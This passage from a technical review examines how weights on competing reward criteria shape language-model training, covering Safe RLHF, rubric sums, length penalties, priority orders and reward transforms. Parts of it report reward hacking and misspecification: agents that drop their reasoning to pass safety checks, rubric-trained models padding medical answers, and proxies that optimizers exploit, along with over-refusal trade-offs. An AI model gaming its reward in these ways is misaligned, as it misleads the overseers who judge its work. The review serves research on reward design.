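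Of the requirements, repeated runs take the most compute. If the scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, each weighting needs eight runs for a one-point difference between two weightings' mean scores to be twice its standard error. Four weightings would then need 32 runs. Yu and colleagues report about 16 hours per run on a machine with eight GPUs, so 32 runs of that length would take about three weeks on one such machine.

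## Experiments with competing goals

Most criteria in a rubric describe parts of the same good answer, so an answer that meets one often meets the others. But some goals can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or accuracy and brevity, and the theory predicts that weights matter more for these. Several teams have tested this by training the same model repeatedly with different weights. The effects they found range from almost none to a complete breakdown of training.

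### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, using two scores learned from crowdworkers' judgments. The reward R estimated how helpful an answer was, and the cost C how harmful it was. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer scores high on both and a refusal scores low on both.

Dai and colleagues trained seven models to maximize R − νC, with the weight ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models. The researchers' curve for these models shows a gradual trade-off.

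Most of these weights are extreme. Suppose R and C have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Under the normal model from the section on optimization pressure, ν = 5 already produces 98% of the harmlessness gain available from training on harmlessness alone, but only 20% of the available helpfulness gain, so raising ν to 100 can change little. By comparison, the combined scores at ν = 1 and ν = 2 correlate .95.

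The team's method, Safe RLHF, adjusts the weight during training. The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and the weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. Adjusting the weight gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the seven fixed weights. After three rounds of training, each with new data, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B.

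In principle, a fixed weight could do as well as the adaptive method. With a KL penalty, the policy that is most helpful within a limit on average cost also maximizes R − νC for some constant ν. Dai and colleagues tried only two moderate values, so they may have missed the right one. The adaptive method may also have helped by using different weights at different stages of training.

Later researchers mostly changed the limit or how they enforced it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including HC-RLHF, which aims to meet the safety limit with high confidence, not just on average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) went back to a fixed penalty.

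### Relevance against completeness

A much smaller change in weights had a large effect in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). The researchers trained T5-large, an older language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. They used separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and varied only the relevance weight, keeping accuracy at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

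| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Rouge | Words or word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 | 48.96 | not given |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 48.72 | 110 |

If the three rewards were standardized and uncorrelated, the combined scores with relevance weights of 0.4 and 0.2 would have a correlation of .96. Yet the model trained with the higher weight produced much more relevant but less complete outputs than the other model, and its outputs were less complete than before training. Relevance and completeness change gradually but steeply with the weight.

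The reward formula suggests why. Each relevant part of a sentence adds the relevance weight to the reward, and each irrelevant part subtracts it. Each factually accurate sentence adds 0.5, and each inaccurate one subtracts 0.5. Suppose the model copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two parts from a passage. At a relevance weight of 0.4, the sentence lowers the reward by 0.3 (0.5 − 0.8). At 0.2, it raises the reward by 0.1 (0.5 − 0.4). The weight therefore determines whether lengthening an answer this way raises the reward, and a correlation computed over answers of similar length could miss this.

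Rouge, which measures overlap with a human-written answer, varied by only 1.2 points between the three weights. But the choice of weight decided whether training improved the score. The middle weight raised it by just 0.97 points over the starting model, and the other two lowered it or raised it very little.

Removing a reward did more damage. Without the relevance reward, answers grew to 179 tokens as the model copied long stretches of the passages, and Rouge on the development questions fell from 43.13 before training to 38.52. Without the completeness reward, Rouge was 43.61, compared with 44.29 when the model trained on all three rewards.

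### Frontiers from two rewards

*Rewarded soups* (2023) traced whole trade-off curves. For news and Reddit summaries, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on weighted sums of two rewards, one focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy, with a range of weights. They also tried a method that needs fewer training runs, in which they trained one model on each reward and then averaged the two models' parameters in different proportions.

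Averaging parameters and training on weighted rewards gave curves of similar shape. The researchers compared them by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On the news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging parameters and 0.340 for training on weighted rewards. On Reddit, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. The curves bulged outward, a shape that lets a change in weights move a model gradually from one goal towards the other.

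The same study found different results on other tasks. For image generation, the rewards were two models of aesthetic taste, and training on one also improved the score on the other. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second model even improved the score on the first. For locating objects in pictures, training for small objects made the model worse on large ones, and training on small, medium and large objects together barely changed its performance. This matches the prediction for strongly conflicting criteria.

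### Accuracy, conciseness and clarity

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three fixed sets of weights. The accuracy-focused set gave accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two goals 0.25 each. The efficiency-focused set gave accuracy 0.25 and the others 0.375 each, and the balanced set weighted all three equally. They used GRPO and two related algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO.

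The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens. Each entry averages the checkpoints on a run's Pareto frontier. The second row for each algorithm comes from experiments with a decaying learning rate and almost no limit on the size of each update.

| Algorithm and settings | Accuracy-focused | Balanced | Efficiency-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, constant rate | 83.2%, 701 | 83.2%, 687 | 83.7%, 650 |
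| GRPO, decaying rate | 83.6%, 831 | 83.0%, 861 | 83.5%, 842 |
| REINFORCE, constant rate | 78.9%, 837 | 79.8%, 872 | 77.8%, 676 |
| REINFORCE, decaying rate | 76.4%, 1,375 | 76.0%, 1,336 | 75.5%, 1,361 |
| RLOO, constant rate | 82.7%, 677 | 82.0%, 720 | 83.0%, 565 |
| RLOO, decaying rate | 81.5%, 1,100 | 82.0%, 847 | 83.0%, 824 |

Accuracy differs by at most two points across the weights in any row. Length varies more, but not consistently in the direction the weights favored. The training settings mattered more than the weights. With the same weights, changing the settings moved accuracy by up to 3.8 points and length by up to 685 tokens.

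Lu and colleagues also found that accuracy and clarity behave almost as one goal. They trained a separate model on each goal and measured the KL divergence between the models. The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed close throughout training, while the conciseness-only model moved steadily away from both. The researchers describe conciseness as "orthogonal" to the other two goals.

If this is right, the theory predicts the flat result. With three uncorrelated, standardized criteria, the accuracy-focused and efficiency-focused sums correlate at .87. If accuracy and clarity are the same criterion, the correlation rises to .98, because moving weight between them doesn't change the sum.

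However, KL divergence between models is only indirect evidence, because two models can stay close when neither has moved far from the starting point. The clarity reward was based on signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as "first" and "second", so a model that already reasoned in steps may have needed to change little to score well. The correlation between accuracy and clarity scores among answers to the same question would be a more direct test.

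The same study proposes two adaptive methods. One multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest model extended the frontier. The weights keep the same proportions, and standard GRPO cancels out a common factor when it normalizes the rewards. So any difference between this method and fixed weights under GRPO should be due to chance. The differences were as large as 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens, more than the effect of changing the weights in either GRPO row.

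### Accuracy against brevity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect of weights in *When Rewards Disagree*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, rewarding it for correct format, accuracy and brevity. Across the fixed weights they tried, accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 42.9% and average response length from 468 to 1,180 tokens.

The best fixed setting doubled the weight on accuracy. The next table compares it with equal weights and with GRAB, the team's method, which sets new weights for each question. Each entry gives accuracy and length, averaged over three runs.

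| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Equal weights | Double weight on accuracy | GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding events, Charades | 38.2%, 1,174 | 40.6%, 846 | 42.9%, 931 | 43.4%, 579 |
| Finding events, ActivityNet | 36.6%, 3,386 | 41.0%, 2,038 | 44.0%, 2,013 | 44.2%, 1,231 |
| General questions, VideoMME | 62.5%, 11,258 | 65.6%, 4,388 | 68.0%, 4,310 | 67.7%, 3,736 |
| Topics, MLVU | 81.2%, 13,187 | 83.1%, 5,327 | 86.1%, 5,310 | 86.9%, 4,536 |

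Equal weights kept between 39% and 59% of the accuracy gain from doubling the accuracy weight, with answers of about the same length. Under the normal model with uncorrelated criteria, they should have kept 71%. A correlation of about −.3 to −.6 between accuracy and brevity would explain the gap. Part of the gap could also come from comparing equal weights with the best of several settings.

By contrast, halving the weight on length had almost no effect in the sweep by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, described earlier, even though the two goals competed. When the researchers trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

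*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) used the same 7-billion-parameter model with a length reward that keeps rising as answers get shorter, rather than only checking a limit. The trade-off was gradual. Raising γ, a parameter of the paper's adaptive method, moved the model towards higher accuracy and a lower length reward. At one setting, the model averaged 49.9% accuracy with 856 tokens, compared with 47.4% and 855 tokens for a rival adaptive method.

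A small length penalty can also make training collapse. In *OrderGrad* (2026), a model trained with GRPO received 1 point for a correct answer and lost up to 0.2 points for length. The model performed poorly and its output collapsed, even though every correct answer scored at least 0.8 and no wrong answer scored above 0.

Normalization is a likely cause. When all the answers to a difficult question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so normalizing cancels the 0.2 weight and GRPO pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers at full strength. GRPO can also discourage long correct answers. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three correct answers score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three wrong ones score 0. The third correct answer scores below the average of 0.255, so GRPO discourages it.

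### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

The two criteria involved in refusal seldom conflict on a single request, because the model should refuse if the request is harmful and answer if it is not. The difficult requests are those the model can't classify with confidence.

Suppose a model thinks a request is harmful with probability p. Answering a harmful request costs the safety weight, and refusing a harmless one costs the over-refusal weight. Ignoring the other rewards, the model should refuse when

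p > over-refusal weight / (safety weight + over-refusal weight)

With equal weights, the model should refuse a request if the probability that it is harmful is above 50%. If safety has nine times the weight, the threshold falls to 10%. The change affects only requests with a probability between 10% and 50%. A model that can tell most harmful requests from harmless ones assigns few requests a probability in that range, so the weights matter little. They matter a lot if the model can't tell them apart and many requests fall in that range.

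In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers used rewards for safety, helpfulness and asking few clarifying questions, plus a penalty for refusing harmless requests, to train a model that handles images and text. In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers fixed this by making the safety weight much larger. The paper only remarks on these experiments and doesn't give results for a range of weights, so it doesn't show how large the safety weight had to be.

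Other developers have avoided weighing the two goals within one answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores an answer for safety if the request is harmful and for task completion otherwise. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using one general preference reward for every request. The balance still depends on how many requests of each kind the developer includes in training, which acts as a kind of weight.

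*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) improved on that trade-off by training a model to reason through risky possibilities while still giving a safe final answer. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives unsafe answers no reward, however helpful they are. These methods are meant to produce answers that do well on both goals, which would make the goals' relative weights less important.

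### Weighted sums against more elaborate methods

Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one model to do several tasks, studied a similar problem before it became common in language model training. The simplest method minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on each task. More complex methods calculate how each task would change the model and adjust these changes when they conflict.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these methods with a plain unweighted sum. Their tests included 40 labeling tasks on photographs of faces and a set of reinforcement learning tasks. Once they added standard techniques for avoiding overfitting and stabilizing training, no elaborate method consistently did better than the plain sum.

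Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced the frontier for models that translate English into two languages. They set the weights by varying each language's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. For French and Chinese, every elaborate method they tested produced results on the frontier already traced with fixed weights. In most runs, the weights these methods set barely changed during training.

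This means that no method beat a weighted sum with suitable weights. The choice of weights still matters, because a frontier contains the best available compromises, and many of them will be poor for a developer who cares mainly about French. Xin and colleagues showed that even the ranking of the elaborate methods changed with the importance they gave to each language, though a well-chosen fixed weighting was at least as good in every case.

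In their experiment with French and Romanian, a weighted sum with shares of about 30% and 70% (presumably with the smaller share for Romanian, which had far less data) gave the best test results on both languages at once. The elaborate methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did much worse. So the weighted sum was the best method in this experiment, but near-equal weights were still a bad choice.

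Kurin and colleagues' result is closer to a defense of equal weights. But they judged their photograph models by average accuracy over the tasks, which suits a developer who values all tasks equally. We can't infer from this result how well equal weights would serve a developer with different priorities.

Newer studies of language models report exceptions, but some of these may reflect weak baselines. Xin and colleagues warned that searching too few learning rates can produce differences six to seven times as large as those between repeated runs. For example, Lu and colleagues' second adaptive method, which sets weights from each goal's effect on the model, reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens when trained with GRPO. It used far fewer tokens than the fixed-weight models trained with the same settings, but the efficiency-focused model trained at a constant learning rate had reached 83.7%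 with 650 tokens.

GRAB is a stronger exception. It matched or beat the best fixed weights on most measures while using 13% to 39% fewer tokens. A method that adjusted a single length weight during training gave answers of similar length to GRAB's but was less accurate on every measure. Li and colleagues argue that the right trade-off between accuracy and length differs from question to question.

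In theory, though, a developer who cares about average accuracy and average length should trade one for the other at the same rate on every question. If 100 extra tokens raised accuracy more on one question than on another, moving tokens to the first question would raise average accuracy without making answers longer on average. GRAB probably did better because it helps the model learn more in a limited amount of training, or because the sweep missed good fixed settings. Its advantage does not show that it would beat the best possible weighted sum.

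### How well correlations predict the effect of the weights

None of the sweeps described here reports how the scores correlated among answers to the same question, so the available evidence is indirect.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a data set related to Safe RLHF, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness reward and its safety label. This suggests the weights should have a moderate effect, and the trade-off in Safe RLHF is compatible with that. But the result pools answers to many requests, so there could be a strong conflict on harmful requests, where more detailed help does more harm, and little or no conflict on ordinary ones.

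In the question-answering study with T5-large, the relevance reward rose during the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. This shows that the goals competed as the model changed, but not how the rewards correlated among its answers at any one time. GRAB calculates those correlations within every group of answers to set its weights, so Li and colleagues had the data, but their main results do not include the correlations. The range of −.3 to −.6 given above is only what would fit the outcome.

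The direction of the prediction holds up fairly well where there is some evidence. Changing the weights on accuracy and clarity, which seemed to agree, did little, while the weights mattered for relevance and completeness, which conflicted. But correlation would not have predicted the results on length. In the NVIDIA experiment, changing the weights on two competing goals had little effect because the model soon met one of them almost completely. In *OrderGrad*, the way GRPO treats groups of wrong answers probably caused the collapse, and the correlation over all answers would not reveal this.

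The conflict also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could shorten its answers without losing accuracy, but Ministral-8B and Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate as their answers got shorter. A developer who measures the correlation on one model can't assume it will be the same on another.

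## Errors that reweighting does not repair

Dawes and Corrigan summed up their 1974 experiments by saying that the whole trick is to know which variables to look at and then how to add. Developers still follow this advice if they choose somewhat wrong positive weights, but not if they leave out something important, reward something they should penalize, or add up scores for requirements when an answer must meet all of them.

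### Four errors compared

Suppose a developer cares about accuracy, clarity and safety, with true weights of 3, 2 and 2 on standardized scores. The table applies the normal model from the section on optimization pressure, at a KL distance of 0.5. It gives the share of the available gain in true value that training achieves, and the change in average safety in standard deviations.

| Weights used in training | Gain kept, uncorrelated criteria | Change in safety | Gain kept, every correlation −.3 | Change in safety |
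|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 (correct) | 100% | +.49 | 100% | +.18 |
| 1, 1, 1 (wrong sizes) | 98% | +.58 | 94% | +.37 |
| 3, 2, 0 (safety left out) | 87% | 0 | 77% | −.49 |
| 3, 2, −2 (wrong sign) | 53% | −.49 | 45% | −.79 |

Equal weights lose little even when the criteria conflict. Leaving out safety loses more, and if safety conflicts with the other criteria, training makes the model less safe than it was at the start. If every correlation were +.3, safety would improve by .37 even without being in the reward. Leaving out a criterion is typically worse than weighting the criteria wrongly, but extreme weights can reverse this. With uncorrelated criteria, weights of 20, 1 and 1 would keep 77% of the gain, which is less than leaving out safety would keep.

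Adding scores can be a mistake that no choice of weights fixes. Suppose an answer is useful only if it is above average on all three criteria, and the criteria are uncorrelated. The starting model gives a useful answer 12.5% of the time. Training on a weighted sum of the scores raises this to at most 37%, whatever the weights, while training on a reward of 1 for useful answers and 0 for all others raises it to 54% at the same KL distance from the starting model.

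### Rewarding the wrong thing

Sign errors can come from the wording of a rubric. If an item reads "recommends antibiotics for a viral infection" and the judge answers yes when this happens, a positive weight rewards the mistake. *V-Rubrics* (2026) prevents this by phrasing every pitfall as something the answer avoids, so a score of 1 is always good. Fan and Yoon reverse the judge's score for such items and subtract the item's weight from the total. An answer that avoids the mistake therefore gets 0 for the item, and one that makes it loses points.

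Developers can also put a positive weight on something that has no value in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small weight of this kind can be disastrous for an agent that acts over many steps. In its main example, an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth M, and the reward function mistakenly gives M/20 for each step in the intermediate state. If each trip to the goal takes 100 steps, making these trips yields about M/100 per step on average, so the agent gets more reward by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the goal.

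### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an incomplete reward becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and over time the robot pushes that reward as high as possible.

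Their example is a company that recommends online content and cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to 100 or less. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, no attribute can fall below 0, and the company rewards only revenue and quality. As the system shifts resources towards these two, the total of all four attributes rises from 16 to 20, then falls to 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.07 each and the other two at 0. Changing the weights on revenue and quality cannot raise this final total, because no two attributes can add up to more than 14.1. A reward that covers all four attributes does much better even with poor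 weights. For example, weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 18.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get more reward.

They also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, each attribute must have diminishing returns or rising costs, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. For example, suppose s units of an attribute are worth 1 − e^(−s) and every unit costs the same. If well-being and revenue both start at 0, moving three units from well-being to revenue gains 0.95 in revenue's value and loses 19.1 in well-being's.

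These results depend on competition for resources and on optimization that never stops. A language model's answers draw on limited resources, such as length and the reader's attention, but making an answer more accurate need not make it less polite. A KL penalty can also stop the optimization early.

Still, developers of language models have met the problem. Loye and colleagues worried that their agents would meet the safety criteria by no longer writing out their reasoning, so they deducted 0.6 points for empty reasoning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an experiment in which researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points out of 100, less than a paraphrase did, because no criterion ruled out that recommendation.

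Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the robot from changing anything the reward doesn't mention. Any gain in the reward is then a real gain, but the developer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, revenue and quality are the right things to reward at first, and the company should stop or change the reward when all four attributes reach 5. This remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and the company acts before the robot has gone too far.

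Adding criteria helps only if the developer can measure them well. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the score from a standard reward model with scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. On questions unlike those used to train the reward models, this prevented reward hacking better than two earlier methods. But using the average to pick the best of many answers gave worse results than using the standard reward model alone, because the attribute scores were poor. Training one shared network to produce both kinds of score fixed this.

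### Misweighted, wrongly defined and too narrow rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt compared several of these errors experimentally. They built nine faulty rewards for simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Some had the right criteria with the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or the right thing in too small an area. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward and checked whether larger networks scored worse on the true reward.

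| Error | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong definition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The abrupt falls happened when networks above a certain size switched strategy. In the traffic simulation, only the larger networks learned to stop cars from merging, a strategy that also appeared in the later experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill, and the reward had no term for political consequences. Pan and colleagues classify this as a wrong definition, although it is also an omission.

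Nine rewards are too few to establish how often each error does harm, and the table may make wrong weights look safer than they were. It counts the Atari reward with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless because larger networks did not do worse. But when one network was trained for longer on that reward, the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers also labeled 16 of 22 policies from two misweighted traffic tasks as problematic compared with other policies.

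The faulty rewards usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even when optimizing them did harm. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same.

These were small networks trained from scratch in simulators. In 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported a similar failure in language models and traced much of it to adding up the criteria.

### Requirements that a sum trades away

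Suppose a judge scores two answers from 0 to 1 on accuracy and politeness. A polite but false answer gets 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and a blunt but true answer gets 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the false answer wins by 0.60 to 0.50. It wins whenever accuracy has less than about 56% of the weight.

A larger weight on accuracy fixes this comparison but makes politeness hardly count, even among true answers. With 90% of the weight on accuracy, for example, a gain of 0.02 in accuracy outweighs a loss of 0.17 in politeness. The developer may want politeness to count for a lot once an answer is true and for nothing otherwise, which no fixed weights can achieve.

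If all scores are yes or no, weights can put the criteria in a strict order of priority. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, passing the first criterion outweighs passing both of the others. But training maximizes the average reward, and some criteria are easier to improve than others. Raising the pass rate on the first criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.4 to the average, while raising it on the second by 30 points adds 0.6. A model may therefore learn the easier criterion and neglect the one meant to have priority.

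*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long and often buried the key advice. In one answer about an emergency, it first mentioned calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters.

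The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that each group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Changing the weights, changing the judge, and shortening the answers by 42% all failed to fix the problem. Raising the KL penalty restored the physicians' score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

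Grouping changes how much reward each improvement adds. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. Under a sum, learning to meet one of them always adds a third of the group's weight. If the group's weight is instead awarded only when all three are met, the gain from learning one depends on how often the model meets the other two. If it meets each of them independently 20% of the time, learning the third adds 4% of the group's weight on average. At 90%, it adds 81%. The model therefore gains little from learning an easy criterion in a group it usually fails.

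The full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up the criteria was probably not the only cause of the drop. Ordinary sums also did not do this damage in every field. For writing, two judge models almost always preferred the model trained on a weighted sum to the untrained one.

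### Thresholds

Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response", but the weighted sum counts it only 1.4 times as much as an important one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the definition literally, giving no reward to an answer that scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Other answers get the usual weighted sum. *V-Rubrics* similarly cancels an answer's credit if a pitfall is confirmed. Safe RLHF's limit on average harm is looser, because a model can stay within it and still give some very harmful answers.

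The strictest threshold rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared this with rewarding the fraction of criteria met when training a model to follow complex instructions. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the fractional reward and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. The test's scoring also gave an advantage to answers that met every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched it better.

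### Strict priority

Under a strict priority order, a gain on a less important criterion can never make up for a loss on a more important one. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares such an order with weighted sums for robots. Its method adjusts each planned movement in small steps, without retraining the robot's policy, and puts feasibility ahead of the user's preferences. Each step moves the plan towards those preferences, with just enough correction to stop it from becoming less feasible. The correction therefore varies with the situation, while a weighted sum gives feasibility the same weight in every situation.

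In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move a rod past six obstacles along a requested route. Jia and How increased the step size, which made the preference conflict more strongly with avoiding obstacles. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Method | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Weight of 0.1 on feasibility | 95.6 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
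| Weight of 1 on feasibility | 100.0 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| Weight of 10 on feasibility | 89.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 |

A weight of 1 worked best at the smallest step size but much worse than a weight of 0.1 at the largest. The priority order matched or beat every weight with its own setting unchanged, although its success rate also fell at the largest step size. Jia and How do not claim a significant advantage in average success. The clearer benefit was easier tuning. In a separate sweep, the priority order succeeded every time with settings from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1.

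The priority order had a larger advantage in a simulated delivery task, where the robot had to avoid curbs it could not climb and, if possible, stay off lawns. With the priority order, the robot completed 56 of 60 deliveries on average and drove 2.6 meters on grass per trip. With the three best weighted sums, it completed 50 to 51 and drove 6.3 to 6.8 meters on grass. Its trips were about 9 meters longer with the priority order. Jia and How explain that a long route can cross much more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one trip may fail on another. On a set of short household tasks, where the penalties varied less, a tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority order.

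In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) also trained language models with a priority order, on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main reward and secondary rewards, mostly for suitable length. The secondary rewards counted for little on answers that failed the main criterion, but removing them still raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered its writing score by 5.3.

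Part of the problem came from normalizing each reward separately. In a group of eight correct answers, an answer whose length score is only 0.01 lower than the rest can be penalized more than a wrong answer would be in a group where half the answers are wrong.

CONCUR makes the smallest changes needed to keep the secondary scores from favoring an answer with a lower main score. For example, if the answer with the higher main score has the lower length score, both answers get the average of their length scores. By default, answers with a perfect main score also get equal secondary scores. On average over the four tasks, CONCUR did better than keeping the secondary scores unchanged or dropping them.

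*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) uses a separate teacher model for each goal. For each answer, the student learns from the teacher for the most important goal that the answer does not meet, and the method removes any part of the training signal that works against a more important goal. The method preserved the top-priority abilities better than the other methods tested.

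### Making a sum mean "good on every count"

A developer can also keep the sum and transform the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation for reward models trained on human comparisons. They call an answer good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and replace the reward r with the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

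u = log(1 / (1 + e^−(r − reference reward)))

The expression inside the logarithm is the sigmoid function, so the transformation is called log-sigmoid. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. If the judgments of an answer on each criterion are independent, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each answer's ordinary rewards add up to 4.39, so training favors neither. But the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria, and the second has a 45% chance. If the two answers start out equally likely, training with the transformed rewards makes the first 1.8 times as likely as the second when β = 1, and nearly 400 times as likely when β = 0.1.

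The transformation also reduces the benefit of improving an already good answer. At β = 1, raising an answer's probability of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer ten times as likely under the ordinary reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed reward.

Wang and colleagues used transformed rewards to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and compared the results with the best of nine weighted sums of the ordinary rewards. At every KL distance, the transformed rewards more often produced answers that beat the starting model's median on both criteria. Models trained with them also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The measure favors answers that are good on both criteria, as the method does, but the result shows that a wide search over weights did not find an equally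 good sum.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues took a similar idea from the economics of diminishing returns. They doubled harmlessness scores below 0 and replaced each score r above 0 with ln(r + 1). A score of −1 becomes −2, while a score of 3 becomes only 1.39. They left the helpfulness scores unchanged. They then compared a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained on a plain sum. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the first model 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The comparison used only equal weights, so a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved a similar result.

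### The case for sums

A weighted sum is simple, and it lets a model learn from nearly every group of answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the fraction of criteria met as the reward for this reason, in training tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. Suppose a task has 20 independent criteria and the model meets each of them 80% of the time. Only about 1% of its answers meet all 20, and 83% of groups of 16 answers contain none that do. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from those groups.

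Strict rules can also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and a task has 20 criteria. If the reward is a sum, a perfect answer loses 2% of it on average. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it loses the whole reward about a third of the time. Priority orders have a related weakness. In CONCUR, any difference in the main score overrides the secondary scores, even if that difference is only noise.

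The alternatives also require choosing numbers. Wang and colleagues note that their reference rewards act much like weights, because lowering the reference for one criterion shifts the emphasis to the other. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues stopped doubling the low scores but kept the logarithm, their model won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons because it often avoided answering.

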